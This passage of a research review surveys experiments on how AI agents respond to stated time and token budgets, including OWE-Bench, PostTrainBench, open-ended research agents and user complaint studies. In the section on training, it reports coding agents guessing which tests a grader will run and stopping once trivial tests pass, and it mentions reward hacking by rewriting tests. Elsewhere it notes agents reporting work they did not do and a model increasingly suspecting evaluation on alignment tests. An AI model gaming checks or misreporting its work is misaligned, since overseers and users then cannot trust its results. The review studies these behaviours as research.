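Task reward is the raw grade, and points rescale it so that the starting solution counts as 0. A rise of 0.11 on the aircraft task therefore becomes 14.3 points. The 95% intervals for the gains are 8.2 to 20.7 points for aircraft design at eight hours, 2.1 to 19.3 for aircraft design at sixteen hours, and 3.6 to 10.5 for storm surges. The sixteen-hour result is the weakest because its interval is the widest and the eight-hour runs used for comparison took place three days earlier.

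When its instructions gave it eight hours, Opus still finished 38 of the 48 aircraft runs and 40 of the 48 storm-surge runs within four. But on average it worked about twice as long on the aircraft and about 50% longer on the storm surges than when its instructions said four hours, so the averages don't support the conclusion that it did better work in the same amount of time. Most of the extra work would have fitted within four hours, but Opus didn't do it when that was the stated limit.

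The runs that went past four hours could also account for some of the gain. Cole and colleagues do not give separate scores for them, but we can work out how good they would have had to be to account for all of it. Suppose the 38 shorter aircraft runs scored no better than the four-hour runs. The other ten would then have needed an average reward of

0.434 + 0.111 × 48/10 = 0.97,

where 0.434 is the four-hour average and 0.111 is the gain. A reward of 1 is the ceiling, and only one of 112 attempts on the benchmark's leaderboard reached it. The same calculation for the eight long storm-surge runs gives 0.87, compared with a four-hour average of 0.47. So the runs that finished within four hours very probably improved too, especially on the aircraft task. The longer runs might still have contributed a lot. If the ten long aircraft runs averaged 0.25 more than the four-hour runs, they would supply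 nearly half of the gain.

On the aircraft task, runs with a four-hour limit typically ended after 1.1 hours, so enforcement didn't keep them short. Opus responded to the longer limit partly by working past four hours, so those long runs don't weaken the case that the stated limit made the difference.

Cole and colleagues also read all 720 of Opus's runs from a larger experiment on five tasks, which included the four-hour and eight-hour aircraft runs. On the aircraft task, Opus always used all twelve test flights and typically submitted 15 to 20 minutes after the last one. It made its twelfth flight after a median of 51 minutes when it had four hours and 79 minutes when it had eight. With sixteen hours, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart as with eight and kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last one. The number of flights stayed the same, so the better designs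 probably came from more analysis between and after them.

On the other four tasks, Opus read its deadline in its first or second step and stopped when it judged that too little time remained to make another change and check it fully. On a concrete building design task, it used on average 84% of a four-hour limit and 79% of a two-hour limit, which left about 38 and 25 minutes. That margin is sensible if a late change might break the design. Stopping early is harder to justify on the aircraft task, where Opus often stopped with hours remaining because it had no flights left to test a change.

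GLM-5.3 did not respond in this way. In 24 aircraft runs at each limit, it worked for 1.57 hours when it had eight hours and 1.61 hours when it had sixteen. It made its flights at the same pace and stopped about 16 minutes after the last one. Its average reward was 0.15 in both cases, below the 0.23 of the design it started with, so the scores are a poor test of whether more time could have helped. The working times suggest that GLM-5.3's usual routine on this task takes about an hour and a half, and that only a shorter limit affects it. This would also explain why, across the benchmark, GLM-5.3 used nearly all of the shortest limits but a smaller share of the longer ones.

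### One long run or two shorter ones

If agents do less under a shorter limit, a developer might still benefit from short runs by making several and keeping the best. Cole and colleagues tested this with 1,440 runs of Opus and Sol on five tasks. They compared one run at the full limit with two independent runs at half the limit each. From each pair, they submitted the result that scored better on the example cases available to the agent.

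The full-length run scored an average of 5.7 points higher (4.2 to 7.2). This table shows, in points, how the difference arises.

| Task | Full limit | Lost by halving the limit | Regained by choosing the better of two | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to handle longer texts | 8 hours | 17.8 | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| Aircraft design | 8 hours | 14.1 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Concrete buildings | 4 hours | 9.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
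| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 4 hours | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Arranging a program's functions in memory | 4 hours | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 9.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Even picking the better of the two short runs by their hidden grades would have scored 3.4 points below the one long run on average. McFadyen and colleagues found the opposite on Humanity's Last Exam, where ten short runs solved more questions than one long run. The results may differ because an exam question needs a fresh idea more than a long effort, while engineering involves improving the same design over time. The number of short runs also differed, as Cole and colleagues tested no more than two.

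Halving the time limit lowered both models' scores by similar amounts, although they use time very differently. Sol lost about 8.5 points and used more than 97% of its time in most runs. Opus lost 10.9 points, but only one of its runs used that much.

Cole and colleagues then asked whether a shorter limit makes agents work in a more focused way. They compared the final results of half-length runs on the building and memory tasks with snapshots of full-length runs at the halfway point. The scores were about the same, differing by 1 point (interval −4 to 2). On these tasks, agents with the shorter limit seem to have done much the same work as agents with the full limit did in their first half.

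METR asked whether a curve read off long runs matches one made from fresh runs at each budget. Cole and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar answers at the halfway point, but they chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it covers only two tasks. The methods would probably diverge on the aircraft task, where Opus spaces its test flights according to the limit.

### An extra hour for finished work

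Scores rise more slowly towards the end of a run. On the building and memory tasks, the score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and about 2 in the last.

To see what more time would add, Cole and colleagues gave each of the 192 finished results from full-length runs on those two tasks to a new run of the same model for one more hour. The score rose by an average of only 0.5 points (−1.0 to 2.0). Three of the four combinations of model and task improved by 1.8 to 2.9 points, but Opus lost 5.1 points on the memory task. Its score on the example cases stayed flat, so it had no sign that its changes were making the results worse.

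This is close to a direct test of whether agents stop too early, and on average the extra hour gave little sign that they had in these runs. But the new run received only the finished files and had to understand them from scratch, so an agent that kept going might have gained more. The agents had also already used most of the four-hour limit on both tasks, so we can't tell from this result whether Opus should have continued on the aircraft task when it stopped with five hours left.

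More time can also lead an agent to replace good work with worse. Across the models on the aircraft task, the best version submitted during a run scored an average of 0.047 higher in task reward, or about 6 points, than the version left for grading.

In a second set of continuations from the same 192 results, agents were told to test each change against the existing version and keep the original if nothing proved better. They resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs instead of 3%, but their average score was no higher. In a separate experiment, instructions to research earlier work before writing any code led agents to search the web in 79 of 80 runs, but they scored the same as agents with the same instructions and no web access. Of the instructions Cole and colleagues tried, only the time limit changed both the agents' behavior and their scores.

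### Announcing a token budget to coding agents

Nabi and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they are told about a budget than when the harness enforces it without telling them. Their main model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model. The main set of tasks, from the HumanEvalFix benchmark, consisted of 136 short Python programs, each with a bug. In every turn, the model wrote a complete new version of the program and received the number of hidden tests that version passed.

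The cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts. Each of the five conditions covered every program four times, which made 544 runs. The placebo described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations".

| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run | Runs that reached the enforced limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (hidden 40,000-token ceiling) | 73.5% | 10,088 | 136 |
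| Statement only (same ceiling) | 76.5% | 9,281 | 121 |
| Silent cap | 53.5% | 630 | 253 |
| Placebo with cap | 60.7% | 602 | 214 |
| Announced cap | 57.9% | 609 | 229 |

Enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20.0 percentage points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0) and reduced the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179.

Telling the agent about the cap did not help. The success rate was 2.8 points lower with the announced cap than with the placebo (interval −6.2 to +0.7). Nabi and colleagues had decided in advance that only a difference of at least 10 points would matter in practice, and the interval excludes a difference that large.

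Announcing the cap raised success by 4.4 points over a silent cap, but the placebo, an unrelated sentence, raised it by 7.2. Without the placebo, Nabi and colleagues might have reached the opposite conclusion. Any added sentence may affect this model, or the mention of an evaluation may have changed its behaviour. They tried only one placebo, so they can't tell which.

One secondary result pointed the other way. When the prompt stated the budget but the harness did not enforce it, agents repaired a share of programs 2.9 points higher than in the baseline (0.7 to 5.1) and used slightly fewer tokens. This comparison had no placebo, so the gain could again come from adding a sentence of any kind. The gain would also not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Nabi and colleagues made.

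Other ways of telling agents about the budget made no clear difference either. Agents that saw a countdown in every turn succeeded in 58.0% of runs, compared with 58.7% for those that saw a neutral message of the same kind. Telling agents to plan their work within the budget gave a success rate of 56.5%, and warning them that the run would end if they exceeded it gave 54.3%. These variants had only 138 runs each, which may be too few to detect modest effects.

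Nabi and colleagues also tried a tighter cap that allowed about one attempt. A small exploratory comparison on 18 programs from the QuixBugs benchmark suggested that announcing this cap raised success by 7.4 points. In a follow-up on the main tasks, with 408 runs per condition, the announcement lowered success by 4.2 points relative to the placebo (0.2 to 8.1). If knowing the budget has any effect on these agents, it is probably a small harmful one.

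A second model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded in 11% of its runs without a cap and in none with a cap. It was too weak to show whether telling it the cap could help.

### Why do the two experiments disagree?

The experiments measure different effects, so both can be right. Cole and colleagues compared two stated limits, neither of which stopped any runs:

Y(∞, 8 hours) − Y(∞, 4 hours).

Nabi and colleagues compared a stated limit with an unrelated sentence under a cap that stopped many runs:

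Y(B, B) − Y(B, placebo).

Every OWE-Bench agent was told its limit, so we don't know whether Opus would have worked longer or stopped sooner without one. Changing "four" to "eight" keeps the prompt's length and subject the same, so the effect Nabi and colleagues found from adding a sentence can't explain Opus's gain.

The difference between the two comparisons isn't the whole explanation, though. In the statement-only condition, the prompt gave Qwen3-Coder a budget of 1,532 tokens, but the model used an average of 9,281. In 121 of the 544 runs, it reached the hidden ceiling of 40,000, about 26 times the stated budget. Opus would be very unlikely to exceed its limit by that much. Nabi and colleagues came closest to varying the stated number under a fixed cap when they stated a budget 512 tokens smaller than the real one. The success rate was 58.7%, almost the same as when they stated the true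 figure.

The repair agents also had very little to plan. Under the 1,532-token cap, the number of failed runs in each condition equals the number that ran out of tokens. No agent gave up early, so there were no voluntary stops for an announcement to bring forward or delay. With about two attempts available, an agent could do little except write a shorter answer. An OWE-Bench agent has hours to schedule tests, start again or submit early. A stated limit can affect the result much more easily when the agent has decisions like these to make.

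Open-ended scoring probably adds to this. The repair agents were told how many tests passed after every attempt, and they were done when all of them passed. In OWE-Bench, no score marks the work as finished, so the deadline is a natural guide to how much work is enough. But GLM-5.3, given the same open-ended aircraft task as Opus, ignored whether it had eight or sixteen hours. It stopped soon after its last test flight, so an agent can decide when to stop even if neither the deadline nor the scoring tells it to.

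Model strength is another plausible reason. Opus scored 41.6 on OWE-Bench while GLM-5.3 scored only 11.8, and Qwen3-Coder-30B is small by current standards. Stronger models may be better at planning around a stated limit. Nabi and colleagues doubt that their result extends to leading models. However, the evidence can't separate the effect of strength from that of training, because each company trains its models differently. Astra and Opus are both strong, yet one works to the deadline and the other leaves a quarter of its time unused.

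Not knowing their token count can't be the main reason for the repair agents' result, because the countdown gave them that count in every turn and still didn't help. It may still matter that they had a token limit while Opus had a time limit, since agents usually can't see how many tokens they have used. Opus tracked time well enough to remark in one run that it had about 23 minutes left.

The lack of decisions to make seems to be the strongest explanation, since it follows directly from how the repair runs ended. It is still unclear how much model strength and the type of budget contribute. Nabi and colleagues have prepared the same five conditions for bugs in full software repositories, where agents need to explore before they can fix anything. They planned to test leading models this way but couldn't pay for the computing. An OWE-Bench condition with a silent limit would also help, by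 showing how long Opus works when it has no deadline to plan around.

### When the form of the deadline matters

An agent may also know its limit and fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words per minute. The agents knew this rule and the total time, but had no clock.

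GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a 2025 model then used in ChatGPT, reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when the prompt gave the deadline once at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the seconds remaining. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents with the countdown were much more willing to accept one. The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time under limits of five to nine turns, so it could negotiate, and its main problem was finishing in time. Agents did better here by stopping sooner, whereas Opus usually gained by working longer.

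Sehgal and colleagues then varied the message. Repeatedly warning agents that the deadline was approaching, without giving a number, led to even more deals than the countdown. Reminding them every turn of the total time helped less. The researchers also asked agents to estimate the time remaining from the number of words exchanged, and compared the results with new runs of the original conditions.

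| Model | Deadline given once | Agent estimates the time left | Countdown in every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

All of these agents knew the deadline, so the study shows how the presentation of a limit affects them, but not whether disclosing it does. The best presentation differed by model. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay, the instruction to estimate the time reduced GPT-5-mini's deal rate within 240 seconds from 98% to 21%.

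## Why do agents stop when much of their budget is unused?

An agent may stop early because it treats the task as finished, because it learned to stop during training, because it misjudges what it can do in the remaining time, or because it has run out of things to try. Different runs fit different explanations, and the studies so far rarely establish which one applies. They do show that agents stop early even on tasks where no score counts as finished. In early 2026, several leading agents had ten hours to train a small language model and usually stopped within three hours.

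### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a model trained only to continue text into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work, to improve one of four small models on one of seven benchmarks. It got no starter code or training data, but it could use the benchmark's scoring script and a command that showed how much time it had left.

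The prompt asked for "maximum performance", and every agent stopped with plenty of room to improve. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2% across the seven benchmarks, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained.

Claude Opus 4.5 checked the timer regularly. In one run, it started training a Google model on about 203,000 examples, and the command timed out after nearly six hours. With just under four hours left, Opus reduced the training set to 20,000 examples and carried on. It finished after 9 hours and 20 minutes, having raised the model's score on programming problems from 0% to 37.3%.

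Other agents used much less of their allotted time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. Rank and colleagues also report average times for two OpenAI models at different reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Average time used (of 10 hours) | Average tokens per run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
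| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 3 h 45 min | 1.1 million | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 4 h 3 min | 1.0 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 5 h 29 min | 1.9 million | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 53 min | 10.6 million | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 1 h 39 min | 29.1 million | 17.8% |

The team also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned the experiment because agents often stopped well before the ten-hour mark. Some later models don't stop so early. Two GPT models, for example, worked almost to the end of every limit set by Cole and colleagues.

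### Do longer runs cause higher scores?

Rank and colleagues found that, among agents using the same harness, those that worked longer tended to score higher. They suggest that agents could improve their results by using more of the ten hours. But the agents chose how long to work, and they also differed in ability. A stronger model may both score higher and find more things worth trying. Success can also lengthen a run, because an agent whose first attempt works has something to build on, while one whose trained model produces nonsense may give up.

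Suppose a strong agent works for eight hours and scores 20%, and a weak one works for three hours and scores 10%. The strong agent might have scored 19% after three hours, and the weak one might have reached 11% after eight. A chart of the two runs would show a gain of ten points for five extra hours, even though those hours would raise either agent's score by only one point.

The table above also contains exceptions to the pattern. GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked almost an hour and a half longer at the high setting than at the medium one but scored 2.5 points lower. Rank and colleagues suspect that its extra thinking filled the context window faster and forced more frequent compaction, though scores vary enough between repeats that the drop could be due to chance. With both models at the high setting, GPT-5.3 Codex did about as well as GPT-5.1 Codex Max in less than a third of the time.

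Changing the time limit gives better evidence. With a one-hour limit, agents scored about 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. This comparison changes the enforced and stated limits together, as most benchmarks do. It shows that a longer limit can help, but it doesn't show how much an agent that stopped after three hours would have gained by continuing.

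In April 2026, the *PostTrainBench* leaderboard added "reprompted" entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In these runs, a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were up. The leaderboard also lists both models without reprompting.

Comparing a model's two scores gives a much better estimate of what it lost by stopping early than comparing different models, because the model, the tasks and the time limit are the same. The estimate is imperfect because a message to continue also suggests to the agent that its work isn't good enough yet.

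### Two attempts at original research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model has shifted from what the model expects.

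Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had five days, later extended to six, $3,000 for model calls, and separate GPU credit. The agents could check all three budgets at any time, and Kirgis and colleagues encouraged them to use whatever remained. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

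The personas agent spent just over a third of its model budget, and the tables agent spent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing model had again recommended rejection. Kirgis and colleagues say a human researcher might have used all the remaining time.

But seven hours is only 5% or 6% of the time allowed. The tables agent stopped 3.5 hours before the original deadline and two hours before the extended one. Both agents therefore used nearly all of their time but less than half of their money. Some of the money may have gone unspent because GPU experiments take hours but need few model calls while they run. In that case, the unspent money doesn't show that the agents gave up.

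The agents seem to have lost more by settling on an approach too soon. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results. The instructions required 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but a second model could waive this if it judged the exploration sufficient.

The tables agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Ten rounds of review and revision each ended in a "weak reject", but the agent never went back to looking for a different approach.

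Kirgis and colleagues think the agents poorly understand how much they can do in a few hours. Models learn from human data and don't seem to recognise that an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but according to the logs the agents checked their budgets often, so they hadn't simply lost track of them.

Two research questions are also too few to show how common this behaviour is. A fault in the harness reset the tables agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's session five times, and each reset lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers had similar flaws despite the very different number of resets. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had found no answer.

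In a repeat of the tables project, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left unused. This time, the harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so we can't tell from this run whether Sol would have stopped early by itself. Even with the restarts, the paper wasn't good. Sol spent most of its money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

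### Does the agent think it has finished?

Stopping early can be the right decision. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching stored text for up to 20 rounds. After each round, it judges whether it has enough evidence. On three of the four benchmarks, it stopped within five rounds for at least 82.8% of questions, and it rarely used all 20 rounds on any benchmark. If the answer is in a single passage, fifteen more searches would be wasted. Without continuing those runs, though, we can't know how often the agent judged correctly.

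An agent can also stop because it wrongly believes it has finished, like the one that mistook a file of 2.6 million records for a file of 49. Rank and colleagues tried to prevent a different mistake, in which an agent misunderstands its harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, can run commands in the background, so an agent might start a training job and send its last message, believing the job would still complete. In these experiments, nothing kept running after the agent finished, so they instructed the agent to wait for every process to end before sending its last message.

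The research agents, however, can't have stopped mainly because they believed the work was finished. Their reviewing model never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. At the original deadline, both agents reported that their papers were still a "weak reject" and listed what they would do with more time. They may still have overestimated the papers, because they gave too much weight to a lenient outside review tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

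### Did training teach agents to stop early?

Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader runs only a few tests, an agent may learn to stop once it has done enough to pass them.

Fu reports seeing behaviour like this while training and evaluating large coding agents, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. An agent would guess in its reasoning which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy tests, and stop as soon as they passed, without meeting the user's requirements. On office-style tasks, agents did a few steps and handed over barely acceptable work, although they could have done considerably better.

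Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole, such as by rewriting the tests so they always pass. These agents did only the work they expected the grader to check, and they did not tamper with the grader.

An example Fu takes from Google DeepMind shows how the incentive works. An agent has to write a test and then a program that passes it. It learns to test only that an empty list produces an empty list, and writes a program that always returns an empty list. The program passes this test but fails on almost every other input.

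This is a practitioner's report with no count of runs and no comparison of models trained in different ways, so we can't use it to determine how often agents behave this way or to prove that training is the cause. Fu says the cause is still unclear. Fu also reports that a simple loop forcing the agent to continue can improve results a lot, but gives no figures.

Fu cites an OpenAI training run in which the model became more likely to say that it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. Early stopping on coding tasks is closer to the capability case, so the finding supports Fu's argument less than it first appears to, although a model could still guess that it is being graded without saying so.

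Guessing at a hidden grader also doesn't explain the early stops in PostTrainBench, where agents had the scoring script and could see that their scores were low. A general habit of submitting work once something runs would explain them better, as would a habit of working for about as long as the tasks they were trained on usually lasted. The second habit may be why some agents with 20 hours stop before ten, and why GLM-5.3 worked no longer on the aircraft task when its limit doubled.

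The change between OpenAI's models also fits this explanation. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after one or two hours of a ten-hour limit, while GPT-6 Astra worked almost to the end of its limits. OpenAI may have trained its later models to persist, but the tasks and harnesses also differed. It would be much more convincing to train two copies of the same model and reward only one for finishing quickly.

### Does the agent misjudge what it can still do?

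An agent that misjudges time can look like one that habitually stops early, because both leave time unused. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 worked for about half a minute on one question when the prompt had asked for 20 minutes. It may have misjudged how long the work would take or failed to keep going once it had an answer.

When the research projects got an extra day, the personas agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs, and the method failed decisively. A test that long wouldn't have fitted into the seven hours that one agent left unused. So an agent can be right that its next big experiment won't fit and still be wrong to stop, because it could run smaller jobs.

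The agents could have done some useful work in a few hours. Both final papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without a full review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, and Kirgis and colleagues had to ask both agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. The agents had read the page limit at the start, so exceeding it suggests that they had also lost sight of their instructions.

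Misjudged time is a less convincing explanation for the shortest runs in PostTrainBench. At its medium setting, GPT-5.3 Codex finished in an average of 53 minutes, with nine hours left. A shortage of time would explain this only if the agent had estimated that any further improvement would take at least ten times as long as all its work so far.

### Has the agent run out of ideas?

An agent may also stop because it doesn't generate any more ideas worth trying. In PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Agents mostly adjusted the data and settings for this method. Only agents using Claude models added reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks.

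Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task, compared with one or two for GPT-5.3 Codex. A lack of ideas might explain GPT-5.3 Codex's short runs, but the model may have written few versions because it had already decided to stop.

A lack of ability may be enough to explain why weaker models stop early. Many Qwen3 Max runs ended after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a usable model, and its average score was 7.4%, slightly below that of the untrained models. Rank and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3 Max's abilities because other models did much better in the same harness.

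The research agents' early ideas were better than their later ones. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones. When the AI reviews pointed out serious flaws, the agents usually added caveats or made smaller claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents wouldn't have reached a positive result even with several more weeks.

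This explanation fits the research agents better than the other explanations do. They judged their own papers inadequate and worked almost to the deadline, and an extra day didn't change the tables agent's verdict on its paper. They listed next steps in their reports, so they had some ideas, but they lacked one good enough to rescue the project, or were unwilling to start again.

In the short coding runs, by contrast, the agents still had useful work to do when they stopped, if Fu is right that forcing them to continue improves their work. A learned habit of stopping is probably the better explanation for those runs, although it rests on an observation reported without figures.

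The reasoning setting can also change how long an agent works. When Rank and colleagues raised the setting from medium to high, GPT-5.3 Codex worked almost twice as long and scored 4 points higher. In pilot runs by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 without reasoning handed in its papers within a few days instead of working closer to the deadline. Each agent had the same time limit at either setting, so something other than the size of the budget determined when it stopped. More thinking may help an agent notice flaws or come up with another experiment.

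### How often do users complain about early stops?

User complaints suggest that people run into the opposite problem more often. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) started with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they identified 6,623 cases in which an agent had not carried out a task as the user expected, and sorted them into 23 categories.

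| Complaint | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Agent used far more resources than the task needed | 603 | 9.1% |
| Agent stopped before the task was complete | 301 | 4.5% |

The 4.5% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't mean that agents stop too early in 4.5% of runs. Nobody knows how many successful or unremarkable runs these users had. People also tend to post about frustrating or unusual experiences, and an agent that runs all night at the user's expense is easy to notice.

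An early stop can be much harder to notice. If an agent updates 14 of 15 files and reports that it has finished, the user may not discover the outdated file for weeks. Mittal and colleagues separately categorize agents that report work they didn't do, which make up 10.3% of cases, and some of those agents probably stopped early too. Users may not complain at all about a complete but mediocre result, even if another hour of work would have improved it a great deal.

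The counts also depend on how the researchers selected and classified the posts. They left out cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. In a check against human judgements, 95% of the cases the classifier flagged were correct, but it found only 66% of the cases people had identified.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said which they had experienced. How common a kind of failure was on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). We therefore can't infer from the Reddit complaints that agents stop early less often than they run on without progress. We also usually can't tell from the complaints why an agent stopped.

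## Can agents tell how much budget is left, and what happens when they are wrong?

In September 2025, the software company Cognition reported that its coding agent sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished because the model behind it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, underestimated how many tokens it had left. Tests in 2026 found that agents also make the opposite mistake, underestimating what a task still needs and continuing to use up their budget. Agents that misjudge their budget can therefore stop too early or overrun it, depending on the model and the setting.

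Before starting another piece of work, an agent needs to estimate how much budget is left (B) and how much the work will use (N). Write B̂ and N̂ for its estimates. If the agent goes ahead only when N̂ ≤ B̂, it can go wrong in two ways:

- It stops too soon if N̂ > B̂ although N ≤ B.
- It overruns if N̂ ≤ B̂ although N > B.

Suppose an agent has 30 minutes left and could run a test that takes 15 minutes. It will skip the test if it thinks only 10 minutes remain, or that the test takes 40 minutes. If the test instead takes 45 minutes and the agent expects it to take 20, the agent will start it, and the harness will end the run before the result arrives.

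### Sonnet 4.5 and the end of its context window

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, gave very precise but consistently low estimates of how many tokens it had left. As its context window filled, it started to summarise its progress and hurried to finish tasks, even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

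Telling the model to ignore the limit worked only when Cognition put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition then found another fix, which was to switch on Anthropic's test version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, but still let Devin use only 200,000. The model then worked normally again.

This is an informal experiment on the stated limit. The real cap stayed the same while the apparent window became five times as large, so the comparison is

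Y(200,000, 1 million) − Y(200,000, 200,000).

The shortcuts should have continued if a real lack of space had caused them. But Cognition doesn't say how many runs it compared, on which tasks, or how the scores differed. It reports that the rebuilt Devin did 12% better on an internal test, but that figure covers all the changes. The long-window version of the model may also have differed from the standard one in other ways.

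Sonnet 4.5 may have miscounted its tokens. It may also have treated the end of the window as the end of the job, a mistake that Anthropic's guidance for the model tried to prevent. A larger apparent window would solve both problems, so the fix also can't show exactly what the model got wrong.

The model also used tokens to manage its window. It wrote more notes to itself when the window was shorter, and in some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

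A low stated budget doesn't always make Sonnet 4.5's work worse. *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?*, a blog post from 2026, reports 250 calls to the model on five short tasks, such as fixing bugs and renaming functions. When the prompt said about 500 tokens remained but the real allowance was much larger, every answer was still correct. However, on a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plan was 35% shorter relative to the code. With a hidden cap of 250 tokens, 82% of answers were cut off and 56% counted as correct.

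These were single answers to easy tasks, and a pattern-matching program scored them. The test may have missed harm that would appear in the long sessions Cognition describes.

### Do later models behave the same way?

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its tests of Sonnet 4.5 and found that compaction alone didn't fix it. The company therefore added context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with a structured handover. The handover has to contain everything the new agent needs.

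Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses these resets as an example of how a harness's assumptions can go out of date as models improve. According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a blog summary of the company's work, the behaviour was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5, which could build an application in one continuous session with compaction. By Opus 4.6, Anthropic could also stop dividing the work into sprints.

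The problem therefore seems to have faded over the next few models, although the evidence comes from the developer and a summary of its work. No comparable report seems to cover models after Opus 4.6. Stated limits still affect later Claude models. Opus 5.5 designed better aircraft after being told it had more time, but that doesn't mean it miscounts its remaining budget.

### How an agent learns what it has spent

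A language model has no built-in clock or token meter, so it has to infer how much time and how many tokens it has used from the text in its context. Anthropic says in its documentation that Sonnet 4.5 receives an update on its token usage after each tool call. That figure goes out of date as soon as the model writes more text. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens before its next tool call, it has to estimate how many tokens it has used since the last update.

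Anthropic says the updates help prevent the model from abandoning tasks too early, which is almost the opposite of what Cognition observed. It isn't clear how Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its remaining tokens could be so wrong if it received an accurate count. Cognition doesn't say what count, if any, the model received in Devin.

An agent can usually check the time by running a command. It can also estimate how long it has worked from test durations, file dates, and log timestamps.

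### Can agents work for a requested time?

*AgentTime* (Michael Ofengenden and Maksym Andriushchenko, October 2026) tests whether agents can work for a requested time, predict how long a task will take them, and estimate afterwards how long it took. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and range from exam questions to training a small language model. The paper tests GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, all at their maximum reasoning setting.

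Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration was usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. The prompt asked the agent to work for the full requested time and complete the task as well as it could.

The researchers removed the benchmarks' time limits, so the agents decided when to stop. A hidden cutoff, set at twice the longest time requested for each task, ended only 41 runs. Agents could check the time but had no access to the timer that measured their runs.

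Someone who sets a one-hour limit usually doesn't mind if the agent finishes in 40 minutes, but here the instruction was to work for the full time, so finishing early meant disobeying it. The results therefore mainly show how well agents can control their time.

In this table, a run is on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration. The typical miss is the average factor by which runs were too long or too short, so 1× would be perfect.

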